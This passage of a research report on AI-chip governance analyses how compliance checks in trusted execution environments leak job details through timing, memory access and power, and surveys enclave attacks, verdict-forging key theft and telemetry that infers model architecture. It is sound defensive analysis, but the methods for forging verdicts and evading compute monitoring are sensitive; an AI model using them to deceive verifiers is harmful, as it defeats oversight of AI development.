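They also extracted signing keys on AMD's Zen 5 server processors from a constant-time implementation of ECDSA. Constant-time code still handles values that vary with the secret, and an eavesdropper can notice when two of those values match in encrypted form.

Defending against TEE.fail would require better memory encryption or a barrier that keeps people away from the wiring. FlexHEG's sealed enclosure would be such a barrier if it contained the guarantee processor's memory.

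### Confidential virtual machines

Cloud companies have largely moved from enclaves that protect one program to confidential virtual machines, which protect a whole operating system and everything running on it. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Ansari thinks TDX is more useful for governance than SGX because in principle it could isolate an entire training job.

The hypervisor still manages much of a confidential virtual machine's memory. *HyperTEE* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists three kinds of event that the hypervisor can exploit: requests for more memory, marks in the page table, and the movement of pages in and out of memory. TDX gives some of this work to a trusted module, but the hypervisor can still see pages being allocated and moved. Under SEV, the hypervisor still does most of the work. A compliance check that requested memory in proportion to the model's size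 would therefore reveal that size before examining anything.

The processor's performance counters are another source of leaks. They count events on each core, such as instructions completed and cache misses. CounterSEVeillance, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, uses them to work out secrets inside a confidential virtual machine. Gloria Z explains that this works because some operations execute differently depending on the values they handle.

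Performance counters are one of the sources of evidence that Petrie and Aarne propose for compliance checks. If the host can read the same counters as the check, it gets much of the same evidence without an attack. Designers can prevent this by hiding the counters from the host. Xu and colleagues note that SGX already stops attackers from using the processor's performance counters against enclaves.

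A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists more attacks. In 2023, CacheWarp was the first software-only attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. In 2024, TDXdown and Heckler targeted TDX, and HyperTheft extracted model weights by observing encrypted data. In February 2025, Google reported a flaw in how AMD checks signatures on microcode, the processor's internal firmware, that allowed an attacker to load a malicious version.

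New enclave designs still tend to rely on other defences to handle timing. *KingsGuard* (Allaqband, S and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor that labels sensitive data, tracks it through every calculation and stops it from leaving the enclave except by approved routes. This would suit a compliance check, which should release only its verdict. The prototype ran 5.7% slower and needed 10.8% more hardware. But KingsGuard does not by itself block timing side channels, so an observer could still see how long the check took. Allaqband and colleagues say designers could combine it with existing defences, and they tested it with one that protects the cache.

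### What the vendors have done

Two research teams separately reported Foreshadow in January 2018. Intel treated it as a bug and fixed it with microcode updates that accompanied changes to operating systems and hypervisors. Anjuna, a company that sells enclave software, explains that the processor now empties the L1 cache when an enclave exits. It also quotes Van Bulck and colleagues' view that Foreshadow exploited an implementation bug and did not undermine the design of SGX.

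Even after a patch, a treaty verifier would have to decide what to do about old verdicts. According to the *Foreshadow* website, the attack probably leaves no trace in ordinary logs, and an attacker who controls the operating system can alter the logs anyway. After a similar discovery, a verifier could reject new verdicts from unpatched chips, but it might never learn whether an operator had forged earlier ones.

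Intel also tried to limit single-stepping in TDX. If a hypervisor keeps interrupting a confidential virtual machine almost as soon as it resumes, TDX runs a random number of additional instructions before returning control. TDXdown evaded this detection by lowering the processor's clock speed, so that a single instruction took long enough to look like normal execution.

Vendors mostly leave access-pattern leaks to software developers. Xu and colleagues considered this reasonable for the small security programs that SGX was originally meant for, because developers of those programs could be expected to deal with such leaks. The attacks by Xu and colleagues succeeded because Haven ran ordinary software written without a hostile operating system in mind.

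A compliance check is more like a small security program than a spell-checker, because engineers would write it from scratch and both sides could review it. But it would read far more secret data than most security programs do, since a model's weights can fill a chip's whole memory. Xu and colleagues warn that access patterns are harder to hide when the secret is large and spread through the program, like an image, than when it is a single key.

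Some of the defences Xu and colleagues proposed change the system rather than the program. Stopping the operating system from withdrawing pages of code would have blocked all of the attacks in their paper. Another option is to let the enclave manage its own pages, with the operating system deciding only how much memory the enclave gets. They were less confident about detecting attacks from unusual delays, because an attacker can stop before the delay becomes suspicious.

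Vendors do not promise to stop physical attacks. In its 2025 security notice *TEE.fail*, Intel repeated that attacks with an interposer are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) for not planning a fix. Chuang and colleagues expect the TEE.fail attack to keep working because, they report, Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through a microcode update.

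The vendors assume that the data centre's operator will keep intruders away from the machines. Chuang and colleagues point out that many customers use enclaves because they do not trust the operator. Some cryptocurrency projects have responded by accepting only processors they can confirm are in a reputable cloud. This would not help a verifier whose suspect owns the data centre, unless inspectors could watch the building.

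### When the host owns the secret

SGX protects a customer's secret from the owner of the machine, but under a treaty the operator will often own both. If a state runs a compliance check in its own data centre, a page-fault attack would reveal only information about a job it already knows. The verifier would like to know more, but it does not control the operating system, as the attack requires. A spy who broke into the operating system could mount the attack, but could usually read the job directly instead.

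This makes much of the enclave record less worrying for the operator's privacy. The record applies more directly when the operator rents chips in a foreign cloud, or keeps its own chips in another state's data centre. The host then controls the hypervisor and wants the operator's secret, which is the situation Xu and colleagues studied. Even here, the check's leaks matter only if the operator also runs the job in a confidential virtual machine, because otherwise the host can read the job's memory.

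Key theft is a concern in either setting, but it threatens the verifier more than the operator, because the operator has an obvious motive to forge verdicts and unlimited time alone with the hardware. Ansari expects that states could dismantle and probe individual chips, but doubts that they could do this to thousands. That limit offers some protection if every chip has its own key, but less against software attacks like Foreshadow, which an operator could run on every machine it owns.

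| Attack | What the attacker needs | What an operator gains on its own machines | What a foreign host gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page faults and single-stepping | Control of the operating system or hypervisor | Clues to a secret rule | The job's size, type or structure, if the check's behaviour depends on them |
| Performance counters | Control of the hypervisor, and counters it can read | Clues to a secret rule | Similar facts about the job |
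| Foreshadow, before the patch | A program on the same machine | The rule itself, and keys to forge verdicts | The data the check reads, and keys to forge verdicts |
| TEE.fail | Physical access to the memory modules | Keys to forge verdicts | Keys to forge verdicts, and some of the data |

Moving the check to a guarantee processor would remove several of these openings. The host's operating system would not manage the processor's memory, so it could not withdraw pages or interrupt the check after each instruction. HyperTEE, a design by Bai and colleagues, gives some idea of the overhead. It moves the management of enclaves to separate cores, which take up less than 1% of the chip and slow enclaves by an average of 2%. But the enclaves still run on the ordinary cores, where they are as exposed to cache attacks as existing ones. A compliance check would have to run entirely on the separate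 processor to get the full benefit.

Ansari adds that a single enclosed processor has more room for defences than the tiny security blocks that some other proposals would scatter across a chip. The processor's power draw would still be exposed.

The record of attacks on enclaves also applies when the verifier wants to keep its rule secret, because the verifier, like a cloud customer, then has a secret inside a machine that the operator controls. If the check's code is public and only some of its numbers are secret, such as a threshold or the weights of a classifier, the operator can prepare as Xu and colleagues did, by running its own copy and learning what each sequence of pages means. If the code is secret too, the operator has no copy to practise on and can only probe the check with different jobs.

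The verdicts alone could reveal a simple rule. Suppose the secret is a limit below 10^26 operations. The operator could submit a job of half that size and use the verdict to decide whether to go higher or lower next. Each verdict halves the remaining range, so 20 verdicts would locate the limit to within about 10^20 operations. About half of them would probably be failures, though, and an operator that kept failing would attract attention. A side channel could remove this risk. If a check takes longer or runs extra code as a job gets closer to the limit, the operator can learn about the rule from jobs that pass.

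## The view that the job gives away more than the check does

A leaky check matters only if it reveals something outsiders can't already learn from the job, and it might not. The check would run briefly on a small processor, while the job keeps a whole AI chip busy for hours or weeks, and the chip's current, heat and radio emissions change with the work it does. If an outsider can already tell from the power cable that a chip is training a model, the operator loses little when a check reveals the same fact.

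This conclusion about compliance checks is an inference from measurements of these signals. The researchers who made the measurements do not draw it. Most of them wanted to help verifiers or warn model owners.

Suppose an outsider thinks a chip is equally likely to be training or running inference, so learning which it is would give them one bit of information. A power meter that identifies the job type correctly 97% of the time leaves about 0.19 bits of uncertainty. Even a check that leaked the job type perfectly would then add only that much. But this applies only to outsiders who have such a meter, and only to facts the meter can reveal.

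### Reading the job type from the power supply

The 97% figure comes from *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second traces of the current entering one Nvidia H200. The traces covered 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, Fourier transforms and an idle chip. Their classifier ignored the total current and relied mainly on how the signal's strength was spread across frequencies. It first separated AI jobs from non-AI ones, then training from inference. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

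Training stands out because it has two phases that inference lacks. Both run data through the model in a forward pass, but training also has a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and an optimizer update, which changes the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp found the optimizer update the easiest phase to recognise. They expect that memory speed limits this phase, which would explain why the current dips briefly and shows a different mix of frequencies.

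The equipment does not need to be fast. Their probe took about 10 million readings a second, but almost all of the useful signal was below 20 kilohertz, and the classifier still reached about 95% when they cut the rate to 38,000 readings a second.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took one reading a second from nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, without using a probe. Across 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU (the type of chip that does most AI work), their classifier separated AI training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. When they trained the classifier on eight of the models and tested it on the ninth, it was more than 99% accurate whichever model they left out.

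They also give a physical reason to expect a difference. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much as inference on it. An operator can spread the energy this uses over time but cannot avoid using it. In both studies, disguising the job could still lower the detection rate.

Kimpson's method compares a chip's current with recordings of its declared work. In a day of recordings, it detected all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, the shortest about five seconds long, typically within three seconds. But an alarm shows only that the work is undeclared, since both forbidden training and harmless scientific computing triggered it.

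A host could use the same method to spy on a customer. After recording the customer's usual work, it could tell within seconds that the customer had switched to something else, but not what the new work was.

These signatures do not always carry over from one set-up to another. Kimpson tested two published classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp on new recordings, also from an H200. One of them labelled every window of prompt reading (the first stage of inference) as training, even though Gargiulo and Kulp's own inference recordings contained only prompt reading. Kimpson's method had a similar weakness. When its reference came from about four minutes of one run, it flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. An outsider who cannot make reference recordings on the target chip should therefore expect to do worse than 97%.

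Jobs have recognisable power signatures on other hardware too. *Minos* (2026) compared two jobs on an AMD MI300X. The language model Llama 3.1 repeatedly pushed the chip above its rated power, while the scientific program LSMS left it near idle, at about 170 watts, between short bursts. *HAWC-Leak* (2026) reports 100% accuracy in telling accelerator workloads apart on a test board, though the method handles only one active workload at a time.

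### From the job type to the model

A model's size and structure are harder to infer than the job type, but some attacks have recovered them too. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used only the power and temperature readings that Nvidia's standard monitoring tool gives to ordinary users. It assumes a cloud GPU divided between several customers. Each customer gets separate processing units and memory, but the power and temperature sensors measure the whole chip, so one customer's readings reflect another's work.

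Chaudhuri and colleagues targeted transformers, the kind of model behind most language systems. A transformer that writes text produces one word or word fragment at a time, and has a longer text to process each time. They saw power rise in steps as the model wrote, with more steps and higher power for models with more layers.

They then recorded 100 two-minute traces for each model on an Nvidia A40, a data-centre GPU. Among nine models they had built themselves, their classifier always identified the number of attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that relate words to one another, and it identified the number of layers at least 96% of the time. For published language models, it identified the right family 89% of the time on average, and accuracy fell only slightly when other programs shared the chip.

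The classifier matched fingerprints against a short list of configurations it had seen before, which is easier than measuring an unfamiliar model.

This result shows that telemetry can reveal a model's design even if it keeps the model's contents private, which complicates a claim by Rahman and Tajdari. They call their counters privacy-preserving because reading them gives no access to the model's weights, training data or hyperparameters, the design settings that include the number of layers and attention heads. But Chaudhuri and colleagues inferred those two settings by reading power and temperature, two of the nine counters, about seven times a second.

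Outsiders can pick up other signals without an account on the machine. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) showed that the magnetic field around a GPU reveals a network's structure, but the sensor had to sit almost against the power cable. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extended the range to several metres with a radio antenna small enough to hide in a backpack.

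The attack relies on radio waves that parts of a GPU, such as its memory clock and voltage regulators, emit constantly. Memory traffic changes the strength of these waves. Each type of layer uses memory differently, so the signal's strength rises and falls as the chip runs the layers in order.

Xiao and colleagues trained their system on 2,560 randomly generated architectures and tested it on 260 others. It labelled 97.6% of the signal with the correct type of layer and got 94.0% of the layers' settings right. Unlike the method in *Energon*, it worked on architectures outside its training data, provided the training had covered their building blocks. On the card they used for distance tests, accuracy on layer types was about 87% at five metres but fell to 42% at seven. Walls of wood, glass or concrete made little difference.

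These results all come from inference workloads on five consumer graphics cards. Accuracy dropped to about 70% when the system was trained on one generation of card and tested on another, so a spy would do best with a copy of the target chip to train on.

The weights are much safer at a distance. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) placed an antenna behind glass, one metre from a consumer GPU running a small language model. They could count the words or word fragments it generated and see that larger batches of requests took longer. They also found traces of the weights in the signal, but to narrow down one weight they needed two million recordings and had to assume they already knew seven of its neighbours. They do not consider the attack practical yet.

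The job mostly leaks facts about the model and the work, and a poorly designed check would probably leak the same kind of facts.

### One measurement for verifiers and spies

A recording that helps a verifier look for forbidden training can also help a spy look for a rival's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp published all of their traces, and Rahman and Tajdari released their classifier, so a hosting company could build on their work.

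An honest operator might shield a chip or add decoy work to hide its activity from spies, but this would look to a verifier like an attempt to cheat. An agreement that relies on power meters would probably have to restrict such defences. It would also give the verifier the job type directly, so the verifier would learn nothing new if the check leaked it too.

But the argument undermines itself if taken too far. If power measurements revealed everything a compliance check needs to know, an agreement could rely on a meter instead of an on-chip check. Governments would want an on-chip check mainly for rules whose compliance can't be determined from outside measurements, and in those cases, by definition, the job's side channels don't reveal the answer.

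### Who can reach the signal

The argument is strongest for a hosting company, which can meter its own cables for weeks. It is weaker for other outsiders because, as Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge, their probe needs physical access to the hardware and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) distinguishes such physical attacks from remote ones, which run as software on a shared machine. The attack in *Energon* was remote, and a cloud company could stop it by hiding the readings from customers. When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings, Nvidia replied that telemetry should be off for sensitive uses, such as confidential computing and chips divided between customers.

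Some remote methods still work when the readings are hidden. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, gave a chip small computing tasks and timed the answers. Other work on the chip slows the answers down, so their timing gives some idea of how busy the chip is, even if its counters give false readings. Monfared and colleagues also note that Nvidia's confidential computing mode is not meant to resist advanced physical and side-channel attacks. Someone with a probe could therefore still read the job's signature.

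The argument fails for a verifier in another country that receives only signed verdicts. This verifier can't measure the chip's power draw, but it can see when each verdict arrives. Unless the operator releases verdicts on a fixed schedule, the verifier could learn about the job from their timing.

| Observer | What the job itself may reveal | What a leaky check could add |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting company with a power meter | Job type, and when the work changes | Exact totals and declared values |
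| Customer sharing the chip | Clues to the model's design, if power and temperature readings are on | Job type or size, if the readings are off |
| Spy with an antenna nearby | The model's layers, on unshielded consumer cards | Little, unless the operator shields the job and leaves the check exposed |
| Verifier that receives only verdicts | Almost nothing | Job type or size, through the timing of verdicts |

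### Shielding and scale

Operators can also reduce what the job gives away. Horvath and colleagues write that metal shielding would prevent leakage at a distance. Xiao and colleagues suggest jamming the signal or running dummy inference alongside the real work, but jamming could disrupt Wi-Fi and dummy work would slow the job. A sealed enclosure like flexHEG's could include radio shielding, but that would not stop someone from measuring the chip's power use with a meter.

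The case for tolerating a leaky check therefore weakens as operators protect the job better. If an operator shields its chips and smooths their power supply, the check could become the easiest thing to watch. Since chips and checks might stay in use for years, designers should compare what the check leaks with what the job reveals now and what it would reveal after such improvements.

Another objection is that most of these experiments used one chip, while a large training run uses thousands. Kimpson's recordings came from one H200 running a model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. But Rahman and Tajdari tested machines with up to eight data-centre GPUs, and detected at least 99.6% of multi-GPU training.

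The type of job may be easier to detect at larger scale. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second. If 10,000 chips do this in step, the swing in their total power is 10,000 times that of one chip. Inference servers mostly work independently, so their power fluctuations partly cancel. The total fluctuation grows only with the square root of the number of servers, so for 10,000 servers it is about 100 times that of one.

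In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on a whole building could detect this rhythm. They expect that real agreements will rarely allow probes on individual GPUs and will more likely put slow meters on racks or buildings. Their detector followed the rhythm even as it sped up and slowed down. Given five minutes of data at two or more readings a second, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

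All of the power data is simulated, so the result still needs a test on a real cluster. Other work with a similar pattern of power use would also set off the detector. But the power swings during training are real, and large enough that data centres and grid operators treat them as an engineering problem. Anyone with access to the electricity meter might therefore detect training without entering the building.

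The model's design is probably harder to infer in larger systems. Xiao and colleagues point out that large models are often split between GPUs, with different layers on each, so the GPUs' signals overlap. They suggest using more antennas to separate the signals but have not tried it. A spy outside a large data centre may be able to tell that a company is training a model but learn little about the model's structure.

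### Facts that only the check would know

The argument's most serious weakness is that a check may handle facts that the job's signature does not contain. The clearest example is the number of operations.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models a chip's power as P = r × F + P₀, where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ is the power for everything else, such as cooling and idle circuits. A meter records only P. If r doubles, the same reading corresponds to half as many operations per second. r varies a great deal because it depends on the number format, the chip's voltage, the values in the calculation and how far the data travels.

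They measured the range of these quantities on Nvidia A100 chips and calculated how much hidden work a power trace could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of the most work the machine could have done in that period in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a format that runs faster. It fell to 5.9% when the verifier had much more information and could re-run the declared work under known conditions.

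These figures are for an operator who is trying to hide something. But a spy estimating the size of an honest job faces the same uncertainty about r, and would rarely be able to re-run the job. A check that counts operations would therefore hold a number that the spy could not reliably get from the cable. If the check took longer for larger counts, the spy could work out the number from its timing.

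The count may also cover work the spy could not observe. A meter shows only the work done since it was installed, on the chips it measures, while a running total for a training run could go back months and include chips in other buildings. Under Petrie and Aarne's counting scheme, if the check took longer to process a longer list of counts, its duration would also reveal the number of chips involved, which a probe on one GPU could not measure.

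Declared values raise the same problem. Under a restricted framework, a check might branch on a model's declared size before the job starts. The chip's current during the job might show roughly how hard the chip was working, but not the size the developer had declared, how close the job came to a limit, or whether it passed the check.

A run can register as training on a meter but not in a check. Kimpson included runs that did all the computation of training but discarded every update, so the model never changed. The method flagged every window of these runs, just as it flagged real training. A check that compared the weights before and after could tell the two apart. If it did extra work whenever the weights had changed, someone watching the check could too.

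## Whether a check's duration, memory accesses and power depend on the job

A check that did exactly the same work for every job would reveal nothing about the job through its behaviour. Most checks in published proposals would do different amounts of work for different jobs, because they read data that varies in size, such as a model's weights or a log of what the chip ran. A designer can usually spot this before building the check by asking what determines the number of steps.

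In the simplest case, a check has a fixed start-up time a and then reads n bytes at B bytes per second, so it takes T = a + n/B. An observer who knows a and B can time the check and solve for n. A timing error of Δt causes an error of B × Δt in n. If the check's design is public, the observer can learn a and B by running the check on their own chip.

### Hashing a model's weights

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, often 32 bytes long. It has to process every byte, so hashing a bigger model takes longer.

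If a secure element hashed 10 gigabytes a second, a 70-gigabyte model would take 7 seconds and a 700-gigabyte model would take 70. An observer with a clock accurate to one millisecond could work out the model's size to within about 10 megabytes, which is probably enough to identify a published model. To estimate the number of weights in an unpublished model, the observer would also have to guess how many bytes each weight takes, since 70 gigabytes could hold 35 billion weights at two bytes each or 70 billion at one. If the hashing speed drifted by 1%, the size estimate for the larger model could be off by 7 gigabytes, but the observer could still easily tell the two models apart.

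*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that shows the same pattern. Its software proves facts about a language model to outsiders, such as which model produced an answer. It runs in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor, connected to an Nvidia H100, and hashes the model's weights along with the prompt and the answer. The paper reports running times to show the system's overhead, not to study leaks.

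| Model | Size | Time spent hashing | Time spent on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Mini | 7.15 GB | 14.59 s | 0.71 s |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8 GB | 16.27 s | 0.79 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 GB | 27.17 s | 0.75 s |

Attestation takes about the same time for every model, but hashing takes roughly two seconds per gigabyte. Phi-4-Mini and Gemma-3-4B both have about four billion weights, yet their hashing times differ by 1.7 seconds. The system hashes about 20 times more slowly than assumed above, which makes small differences in size easier to detect by timing.

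Chantasantitam and colleagues leave side channels to other defences, such as constant-time software. Ordinary constant-time hashing code takes the same time for any two models of equal size, whatever their weights, but takes longer for a longer input. To keep the duration from revealing the input's length, the designer would have to treat the length as a secret too.

What the system hashes also depends on the job. For a single answer, it hashes the model, the prompt and the response. For training, it also hashes the training data, and when the data is too large to hold in memory, it hashes each record as the job reads it. Hashing a record takes about 2.4 milliseconds, whatever the job then does with it. In one training run, each worker process hashed about 572,000 records, which took 24 of the run's 425 minutes. Someone who could see this steady stream of small hashes could tell that the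 job was working through a dataset and count the records.

Hashing the weights only once would limit how often the delay appears. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes them at startup and reuses the result for every later answer. This works only while the weights stay the same. Training changes them constantly, so a check would have to keep rehashing them, and that repetition would distinguish training from inference.

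### Hashing across a whole cluster

When developers split a large model across chips, each chip holds only a piece of the weights, called a shard. The time to hash one chip's memory therefore gives the size of the shard, not of the whole model.

An observer might still learn about the whole run from how often the hashing happens. The random memory copies that Petrie and Aarne suggest for auditors follow a proposal in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would freeze while it copied and hashed its shard, and Shavit warns that all other chips in the run may have to wait for it.

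In Shavit's worked example, each chip does this once every ten days on average, so a run on 10,000 chips would pause about 1,000 times a day, or once every 86 seconds. Because the pauses are random, a day's count would typically be off by about 32, the square root of 1,000, and would therefore give the number of chips to within about 3%. The length of each pause would show the size of a shard. Multiplying the number of chips by the shard size would overstate the model's size if several groups of chips held copies of the same weights, as they often do in training.

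Shavit also points out that firmware has no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network or doing other work, such as climate modelling. This might be good for privacy. If the firmware could tell, and took snapshots only during training, the first pause for a snapshot would reveal the job type.

### Sampling instead of hashing everything

A check can keep its duration independent of model size by reading a fixed amount of data. For example, hashing 1,000 randomly chosen blocks of one megabyte each, at the same illustrative speed of 10 gigabytes a second, takes a tenth of a second for any model larger than a gigabyte.

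Sampling makes the check less likely to catch small changes. If an operator altered 1% of the blocks, the chance of a 1,000-block sample missing all of them would be 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the operator altered a single block of a 70-gigabyte model, the check would have only a 1.4% chance of finding it. Sampling therefore suits rules that an operator can break only by changing much of the model.

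The sample has to be a fixed number of bytes, not just a fixed number of layers. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes a system for phones and similar devices that saves time by verifying a few randomly selected layers of a language model instead of all of them. Larger models usually have larger layers, so the verification time would still vary with the model. The system also starts a new verification after the model writes a set number of words or word fragments. If that number were 100, five verifications would mean that the model had written between 500 and 599 words or fragments. Any check triggered by a job's progress will reveal that progress to someone who can count the checks.

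Sampling also does little to hide a model's size from someone who can see memory addresses, such as the host of an enclave. If the check samples its 1,000 blocks across a 70-gigabyte model, the highest address will typically fall about 70 megabytes short of the end, so the observer can estimate the size to within about 0.1%. To prevent this, the check would have to sample from the chip's whole memory, whether or not the model fills it.

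### Scanning a log of programs

Some checks would read a log of the programs the chip ran, rather than the chip's memory. At Petrie and Aarne's rate of ten one-kilobyte entries a second, an hour of work would produce 36,000 entries, or 36 megabytes. If scanning an entry takes 10 microseconds, an illustrative figure, the scan takes 0.36 seconds, or 0.18 seconds if the chip was idle for half the hour. The durations of hourly checks would therefore give a rough record of when the chip was working.

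The designer could instead trigger a scan whenever the log reached 36,000 entries. Every scan would then take about the same time, but the gaps between scans would show how busy the chip was.

The length of the log also depends on the kind of model. A mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of text through only some parts of its network. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on software for training large models, explains that training such a model involves many short programs to sort the text between those parts, in addition to the large matrix multiplications that every language model needs. An hour of this training would probably leave a longer log than an hour of training an ordinary model.

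The same report suggests that ten programs a second may be too low. A very large matrix multiplication took 19 to 32 milliseconds on a recent Nvidia chip, so a chip doing nothing else would finish 30 to 50 a second, or more if the programs were shorter. A log several times longer would increase the differences in scanning time.

The check also takes longer on some entries than on others. To count the operations in a matrix multiplication, it must read the dimensions of the matrices and multiply them together, but it can skip an entry that only copies data. Suppose a multiplication entry takes 20 microseconds and a copy entry takes 2. A total of 0.36 seconds could then mean 18,000 multiplications and no copies, or 16,000 multiplications and 20,000 copies. An observer who knew only the total could not tell these cases apart, but one who could time each entry would see the order in which the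 job ran its programs.

### Merging the operation counts

The list of operation counts that flexHEG devices would send ahead of their data also varies in length. Each entry takes 28 bytes, 16 for an identifier and 12 for a count. Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the guarantee processor on the network card, and the fastest current cards carry 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second. The times below are illustrative and are calculated for a list sent at this full speed.

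| Chips that contributed | Length of the list | Time to send it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 224 bytes | 2.2 nanoseconds |
| 10,000 | 280 kilobytes | 2.8 microseconds |
| 1,000,000 | 28 megabytes | 0.28 milliseconds |

Encryption would not hide this, because the method that Petrie and Aarne suggest produces output about as long as its input. Someone tapping the cable could work out the number of chips without timing anything, by counting the bytes, subtracting the usual size of the data and dividing by 28. This count would be more exact than any estimate from power or heat.

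The list's length could also reveal the job type. When a device starts up, its list contains only its own entry. In a large training run, the chips exchange results so often that every list would soon include every chip. A group of eight chips answering users' questions would exchange data mainly among themselves, so their lists might stay at eight entries.

Other entries would complicate this estimate. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the list could also record data arriving from outside the cluster, with a 32-byte hash for each item. An inference server might then add an entry for every batch of prompts, so its list would grow with its traffic. Petrie and Aarne also mention that some devices could summarise the counts of a whole group, which would shorten the list and hide how many chips each summary covers.

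The receiving device must then merge the incoming list with its own. At an illustrative 10 nanoseconds per entry, merging takes 0.1 milliseconds for 10,000 chips and 10 milliseconds for a million. The merge lasts about 36 times as long as sending the list, so an observer might find it easier to monitor the processor than the cable. If the device writes to memory only when the incoming count is higher, the number of writes also shows how many chips have done new work since the last message.

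### Stopping early

Programmers often make a program faster by having it stop as soon as it has the answer. Petrie and Aarne do this in their published sample code for approving updates to a guarantee processor. An update needs valid signatures from at least k of n authorised parties. The routine goes through the signatures in order, ignores any from unknown or repeated signers, and verifies the rest. It returns "true" as soon as it has k valid signatures, and "false" if it reaches the end first.

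Suppose an update needs five signatures out of nine and each verification takes one millisecond. The routine takes 5 milliseconds if the first five signatures are valid, and 7 if two invalid ones come first. The time reveals how many signatures failed before the fifth valid one. This is harmless because anyone who has the signatures and the signers' public keys can verify them too.

Stopping early would be a problem in a program that handles secrets. Suppose a check enforces a limit of 10^26 operations by adding up the counts of 10,000 chips that did equal amounts of work, and stops once the total passes the limit. It would stop after about 5,000 entries for a job that used 2 × 10^26 operations, and after about 2,500 for one that used 4 × 10^26. Both jobs fail, but the check's duration shows how far each exceeded the limit. For a compliant job, the check would always read the whole list,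 so its duration would reveal only the list's length.

Early stopping can also reveal the type of a compliant job. Suppose the rule allows training below a limit, and the check first searches an hour's log for a weight update to determine whether the limit applies. In a training job, the search might find one within the first few seconds of the log and stop almost at once, while in an inference job it would cover all 36,000 entries and take 0.36 seconds at the speed assumed earlier. Both jobs pass, but an observer could tell them apart by the search time. This leak would matter much less under a complete ban on training, because the verdict would reveal the job type anyway.

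Even comparing a job's count with the limit can leak information about the count. Some routines compare numbers one byte at a time, starting with the most significant byte, and stop at the first difference. In the 12-byte format that Petrie and Aarne suggest, the first two bytes of a count match those of a 10^26 limit only if the count is between 99.1% and slightly over 100% of the limit. If the routine went on to the third byte for a job that passed, this would therefore show that the job had used nearly all of its allowance. The extra comparison would take only a few instructions, which might be too few to detect with an ordinary clock, but a host that can run an enclave one instruction at a time could count them.

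Designers may find early stopping hard to give up because it saves computing power. They could give every job a brief test and examine only suspicious jobs closely, but a long check would then reveal that the job looked suspicious. Petrie and Aarne's idea of having a language model review the logs has a similar problem. The model would take longer to read a longer log or write out longer reasoning, and it would presumably reason for longer about a borderline case.

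### Looking up a row in a table

A program that takes the same number of steps for every job can still reveal the job type if the memory it reads depends on that type. Under Petrie and Aarne's compute graph approach, a library of predefined operations could help the guarantee processor verify what developers declare. The simplest implementation is a table with one row per operation type, where the check reads the row for the operation it is examining.

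Suppose the table has 64 rows of 64 bytes and starts at the beginning of a cache line, so each row has its own line. The check reads the row for weight updates only when the job is training, and then at every step. An attacker who can see which lines the check has loaded needs to see that row's line only once to know that the job is training.

The order of the lookups could also reveal the number of layers, because similar layers would each repeat the same sequence of rows.

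How much an attacker learns depends on the table's layout. If each row were 16 bytes, four operations would share a cache line, and the attacker could tell only which group of four the check had looked up. A table of 64 rows of 64 bytes fills exactly one 4,096-byte page. If the table started at a page boundary, an operating system that watches for page faults, as in the attacks by Xu and colleagues, would detect an access to the same page whichever row the check read.

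Another lookup in flexHEG could expose the cluster's layout. If each device looked up other chips' public keys in a table stored locally, anyone who could see which rows it read could reconstruct much of the list of chips in the cluster. Seeing those reads would be much harder if the device had its own memory inside the sealed enclosure than if it were an enclave sharing memory with a host.

### Why power follows the data

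A check's power can vary with the data it processes, even when it runs the same instructions and reads the same addresses. A digital circuit represents data as high or low voltages on wires, and uses energy when a wire changes from one to the other. The power used by this switching is approximately P = α × C × V² × f, where f is the number of clock cycles per second, V is the voltage, C is the capacitance of the wires, and α is the share of them that switch in each cycle. The data affects α. For example, all eight input wires switch if a circuit processes the byte 00000000 and then 11111111, but none switch if it processes 00000000 twice.

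Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, measured how input data affects the power draw of an Nvidia A100. They repeatedly multiplied two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices. The chip drew about 239 watts when every element of each matrix had the same value and about 398 watts when the elements were random, although the program and matrix size were the same.

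They then tested matrices that were half random numbers and half zeros. When they mixed the two evenly, the chip drew as much power as it did with fully random matrices. When they replaced the random numbers in the rows or columns with one repeated value, power fell sharply. They concluded that power depends more on how much the values change from one step to the next than on the values themselves. An AMD processor showed a smaller difference, drawing 188 watts for random data and 158 for constant data.

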